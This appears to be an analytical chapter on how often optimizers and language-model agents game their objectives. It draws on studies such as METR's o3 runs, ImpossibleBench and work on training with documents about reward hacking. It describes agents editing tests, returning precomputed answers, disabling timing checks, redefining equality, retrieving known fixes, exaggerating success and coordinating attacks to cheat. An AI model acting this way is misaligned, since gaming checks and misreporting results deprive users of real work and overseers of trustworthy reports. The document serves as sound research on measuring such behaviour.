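Trials without gaming can reverse a conclusion drawn from the cases alone. In the earlier example, ten independent cases were 1,024 times as likely if optimizers have a general tendency to game objectives (a probability of 0.8 per trial, against 0.4 without it). If those cases came from 20 trials, the other ten trials also count as evidence. The probability that a trial produces no gaming is 0.2 with the tendency and 0.6 without it, so each of those ten is three times as likely without it. Together, the 20 trials are about 58 times as likely if there is no such tendency. Ten cases in 20 trials is closer to the eight we would expect without the tendency than to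 the 16 we would expect with it.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early experiment of this kind. They used simulators of highway traffic and of blood glucose in a patient with type 1 diabetes, a model of COVID spreading through a population like that of Austin, Texas, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They defined true rewards for each environment and wrote a total of nine flawed proxies for them. They then trained agents on the proxies and measured both the proxy and true rewards.

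For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the team gave the agent a larger neural network. For four of those five, the fall was sudden and came at a size where the agent switched strategies. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true reward depended on commute times, but the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. If merging slowed all 20 cars to 18 metres per second, and stopping one car on the ramp let the other 19 drive at 20, then stopping it would raise the average speed from 18 to 19, even though that car would never arrive.

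Pan and colleagues changed the size of the network while keeping the environment and reward fixed, which someone collecting anecdotes can't do. Their result supports the argument that flaws in an objective matter more as optimizers improve. Giving a traffic agent finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward.

The count of five depends on how the team defined the true reward. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. The team counted this as a failure because it took the true reward to be the expected cost to a patient with little money. Many readers would count the lower health risk as a success.

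In *Riverraid*, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks did better on both measures, so the team recorded no gaming. But some agents exploited a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it survived without firing. A catalogue would probably have included that case and left out the insulin case. Pan and colleagues also list as not gamed a *Riverraid* proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, although longer training on it eventually lowered the true reward.

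The five cases overlap as well. Three come from the traffic simulator, so grouping the cases by environment gives an inverse Simpson number of 2.3. The team deliberately wrote flawed proxies, so the rate of five in nine doesn't estimate how often agents game rewards that designers write in good faith.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) report on a larger sample in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. Experts labelled 2,156 training episodes from Atari games, MuJoCo tasks, simple grid worlds and three environments built to provoke gaming, and found gaming in 21.3 percent of them. The rate was higher on Atari (28.7 percent) than in MuJoCo (16.2 percent).

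These figures should be read with caution. The study treated energy efficiency as the true objective in MuJoCo, so a robot that ran fast but inefficiently could count as gaming. The paper also describes the same 2,156 episodes in one place as free of gaming. The labels for another 13,091 episodes came from the detectors under study, so the rates for that set are circular.

### Rates in language-model agents

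Newer studies mostly test language-model agents. These are large language models that use tools such as a command line to carry out a task in many steps. Most of the tasks involve programming, and the score usually comes from unit tests, short programs that check whether code gives the right output for particular inputs.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) concentrates on o3, an OpenAI model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran an early version of o3 on two collections of tasks. It found gaming in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 percent) on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in 39 of 128 runs (30 percent) on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program located the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, returned it and disabled the timing check.

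METR suggests that o3 gamed RE-Bench more often because it could read the whole scoring function, though the tasks may also have been harder. All 39 cases came from three tasks, and 21 came from one task that o3 gamed in every run. The cases are as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over 2.4 tasks (the inverse Simpson number).

METR found the RE-Bench cases by inspecting unusually high scores and then reading every run of the affected tasks. HCAST caps its scores, so METR instead had another language model flag suspicious runs for people to review. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an earlier model, the score check found three cases and the language model found four, with two in common, so each method missed at least one case. Capture-recapture uses this overlap to estimate a total of 3 × 4 / 2 = 6 cases, one more than the five METR found. The estimate is based on very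 few cases, and both methods could miss an exploit that looked like legitimate work and earned an ordinary score.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made cheating easy to detect by giving agents tests they could not pass honestly. The researchers took tasks from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short algorithmic problems) and SWE-bench (realistic repairs to software with many files), and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. If a function should return 2, for example, the altered test might require 3. They told agents to follow the instructions when the two conflicted, so any agent that passed had cheated.

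ImpossibleBench tested eight models. When one expected value was changed in each task, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9 percent of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected result, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

These cases count as specification gaming only if we treat the tests as the stated objective, because the agents disobeyed their written instructions. The rates also come from tasks that, like CycleGAN's perfect round trips, had no honest solution, so they don't show how often the same models would cheat on solvable tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, found much higher gaming rates on problems whose instructions didn't determine the expected answer.

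The wording of instructions can greatly change how often a model cheats. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 to 1 percent by changing the prompt. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. But in METR's experiment, instructions hardly helped. On the task that o3 always gamed, it planned to game in 16 of 20 attempts with the original prompt, and in just as many when METR added "Please do not cheat."

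The two results can be reconciled. METR only forbade cheating, whereas the strictest prompt in *ImpossibleBench* also gave the model something else to do. That prompt also had less effect on o3 than on GPT-5, leaving o3's cheating rate at 33 percent. In a further test on SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues let agents hand a faulty task to a human. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

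Later benchmarks cover more models. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests agents that use tools. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), agents delivered work containing an exploit in 132 of 1,300 attempts at very long software projects. The benchmark's defences caught all 132, but the count excludes any exploits that nobody identified. *SpecBench* (2026) reports gaming on Kernel-Bench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, and on ALE-Bench, a set of programming problems unrelated to the Arcade Learning Environment.

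| Tasks | Models | Gaming rate |
|---|---|---|
| HCAST | o3 | 0.7% |
| RE-Bench | o3 | 30% |
| LiveCodeBench, one value altered | GPT-5 | 2.9% |
| SWE-bench, one value altered | GPT-5 | 76% |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Range across models | 0% to 13.9% |
| *SWE-Marathon* | All models combined | 10.2% |
| Kernel-Bench | Three models combined | 78.5% |
| ALE-Bench | Three models combined | 44.1% |

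Averaging these figures would be meaningless. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, warns against pooling such rates. It recommends that researchers state what they count as one trial, whether the agent could see the tests or scoring code, and how they decided that a run was an exploit.

The choice of denominator can change a figure greatly. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game one programming task in about 80 percent of its attempts. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites the same METR report's finding that 16 percent of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating, which leaves out failed attempts to cheat.

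### What the new cases add to the old ones

Language-model agents write ordinary software, so their exploits cannot be due to a physics engine or game emulator. Their cases also add evidence where the master list has little. The agents' most common exploits are interfering with a test and using leaked answers, but only seven of the list's 62 entries involve either.

The closest older cases are GenProg's deleted answer files and the empty list it passed off as sorted. An evolutionary search and a language model work very differently, so the resemblance counts against the idea that one kind of optimizer causes this behaviour, but hardly against the idea that incomplete or unprotected tests encourage it. Hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, as expected, since an agent can hardly satisfy a false requirement it can't see.

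The behaviour also arises differently. The boat-race agent trained on the score it exploited, whereas METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores in these evaluations. METR suggests that o3 learned to cheat during training and carried the habit over. The language-model cases therefore support the claim that gaming learned in training can continue without reward, which the older cases mostly don't address. The boat agent also had no information about what its designers wanted. When METR asked o3 ten times whether an exploit it had proposed matched the user's intention, it answered no every time.

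A comparison of related models offers some evidence that optimization causes the behaviour. *EvalSafetyGap* cites exploit rates of 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, which was built by training DeepSeek-V3 further with reinforcement learning. Because both models share the same original training data, differences in that data can't explain the gap. The survey calls the result suggestive, since it covers only one family of models on one benchmark.

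METR also paid human experts to score as highly as possible on its tasks, and it knows of only one who gamed a task in the way the models did, so the tasks don't lead everyone to cheat. But the experts had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clocks late, and METR did occasionally see that.

Specification gaming also occurs outside tests. Rogero cites a study in which the research group Transluce found agents exaggerating their success or weakening the checks on their work in real coding sessions. Nearly 2 percent of the transcripts contained a severe case. These findings count against the explanation that models misbehave only because evaluations resemble puzzles to beat.

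### Many runs, few models

METR's 1,215 runs of o3 are strong evidence about o3, but they are weaker evidence about language models in general because they all use the same trained network. By Kish's formula, even a correlation of 0.1 between runs reduces the effective sample size from 1,215 to about ten.

The exploits in *SWE-Marathon* are similarly concentrated, with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounting for 96 of the 132. GPT-5.5 delivered an exploit in 26 percent of its 200 attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22 percent of its 200, and Claude Opus 4.7 in one of its 200.

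Differences this large also limit how much a shared grader can explain. All three models faced the same benchmark, so a weakness in its tests can't explain why one model's rate is 52 times as high as another's. The low rate also counts against the claim that any capable optimizer will exploit whatever flaw is available. But a developer may have trained the tendency out of that model, in which case its low rate is little evidence of what optimization produces by default. Such training may have only partly worked, since Rogero reports Thaman's finding that models that don't game standard tasks may do so on harder versions.

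Comparisons between commercial models conflict on whether more capable models game more. According to Rogero, a report by the software company Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern, except among Claude models, while *SpecBench* found that more capable models game less. Pan and colleagues got a clearer result because they changed only network size, whereas two commercial models usually differ in size, training data and safety training at once.

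METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before deployment and detected a higher cheating rate than in any public model it had run with the same software. It also estimated the length of task, measured in human working hours, that the model could complete in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement.

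### Shared tests and pooled datasets

Many studies build on the same few benchmarks. Zhong and colleagues altered SWE-bench, and *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) also uses it, along with the Terminal-Bench tasks. That paper reports that leading models tend to obtain the answers to hard problems instead of working them out. Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, and the model judged that 63 percent of the successful solutions had retrieved a known fix. An agent can retrieve a fix only if somebody has published it, so these results share a cause that private tasks would remove.

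A pooled dataset can make this overlap hard to see. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets, totalling 92,761 rows, to test how well language models detect gaming. That total is not a count of gaming cases, because about 72 percent of the rows are multiple-choice questions, many others are honest responses included for comparison, and some of the gaming is behaviour that researchers deliberately elicited. Several of the datasets also pair an honest and a dishonest response to the same prompt.

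One of the eleven is MALT, which METR (2025) built from agents' attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench. A reader who cited METR's task results, MALT and *RH-Detect* as three sources could be counting material from the same two task collections three times. Quan and colleagues record each row's origin, so a careful user can avoid this.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Studies of ordinary errors suggest that models from different companies are not very independent when given the same tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had guessed at random among three wrong options. Errors were more correlated between models that shared a developer or an architecture, but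 the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

Neither study measured gaming, and correlated exam answers or Atari scores don't prove that models' exploits are correlated. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated in clearly different ways. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and o3 used each of four kinds of cheating more than 14 percent of the time. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, which come from different companies, edited the tests in more than 79 percent of their cases.

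Researchers could measure the overlap directly by comparing which tasks each model games. GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of those contradictory tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 on 50 percent. Both would cheat on about 27 percent of the tasks if their choices were independent, and on 50 percent if they overlapped completely. An overlap near 50 percent would not show what caused it, however, because some tests are easier to cheat than others.

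Correlated errors also affect the measurements. Many studies use language models to find or classify gaming. Goel and colleagues found that language-model judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. A judge might also be more lenient towards cheating by a similar model, which would distort comparisons between companies.

Adding more judges may not help much. The four strongest judges that Quan and colleagues tested on all six sources were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the same two sources, MALT and a second set of long tool-use transcripts. That could be because long transcripts are hard for any reader, but whatever the reason, agreement among the four is less reassuring than four independent checks would be.

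### Have the models read the catalogues?

Unlike the older optimizers, language models learn from public text, which probably includes the master list, the 2018 collection and many retellings of the boat race. If such text makes gaming more likely, the catalogues have helped to cause some of the new cases, which are therefore not independent of the old ones.

In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training on text about gaming can have this effect. They generated two sets of documents, one describing Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other describing it as never doing so. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking. They trained models on one set or the other, then briefly gave them further training that rewarded only the correct response format. Models trained on the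 first set flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests in programming tasks. Models trained on the second set did these things as much as before or less.

Further training of the kind companies give their products removed the overwriting and the deceptive reasoning but left slight increases in milder gaming. The experiment therefore shows that text alone can shift the behaviour, but it doesn't suggest that text explains rates such as 76 percent. The documents also made claims about Claude itself, whereas the catalogues describe boats, robots and simulated creatures, so the catalogues may have a weaker influence.

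*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a design that could help separate these causes. It trains four small models from three developers on programming problems. A leaky grader supplies the reward, while a strict grader checks the same answers without affecting training. In one version, the models first read documents about how the testing environment works. A similar experiment could give the catalogues to only one of two groups of models, then compare the gap between the two graders' pass rates in each group.

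### Who runs the tests

The organizations that test models are another shared source. CNN in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September 2026 reported on unauthorized intrusions by models from Meta and Google, both in tests run by one contractor, Irregular. Because the contractor was the same, the two companies' cases together provide little more evidence than one case would against the suggestion that its test setup was at fault.

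Counting agents can be as misleading as counting companies. Rogero describes how OpenAI models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and several other victims in July 2026, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. The agents had found a way to exchange messages and coordinated their actions, so each additional agent added little independent evidence.

When a study depends on companies' participation, cases can be missing, as in the catalogues. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR let participants withdraw silently before approving the use of their private information, and let them redact what they had shared. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor relevant to its main conclusions. METR could count all its runs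 on the models it received, but readers can't tell from the report whether another company took part and withdrew.
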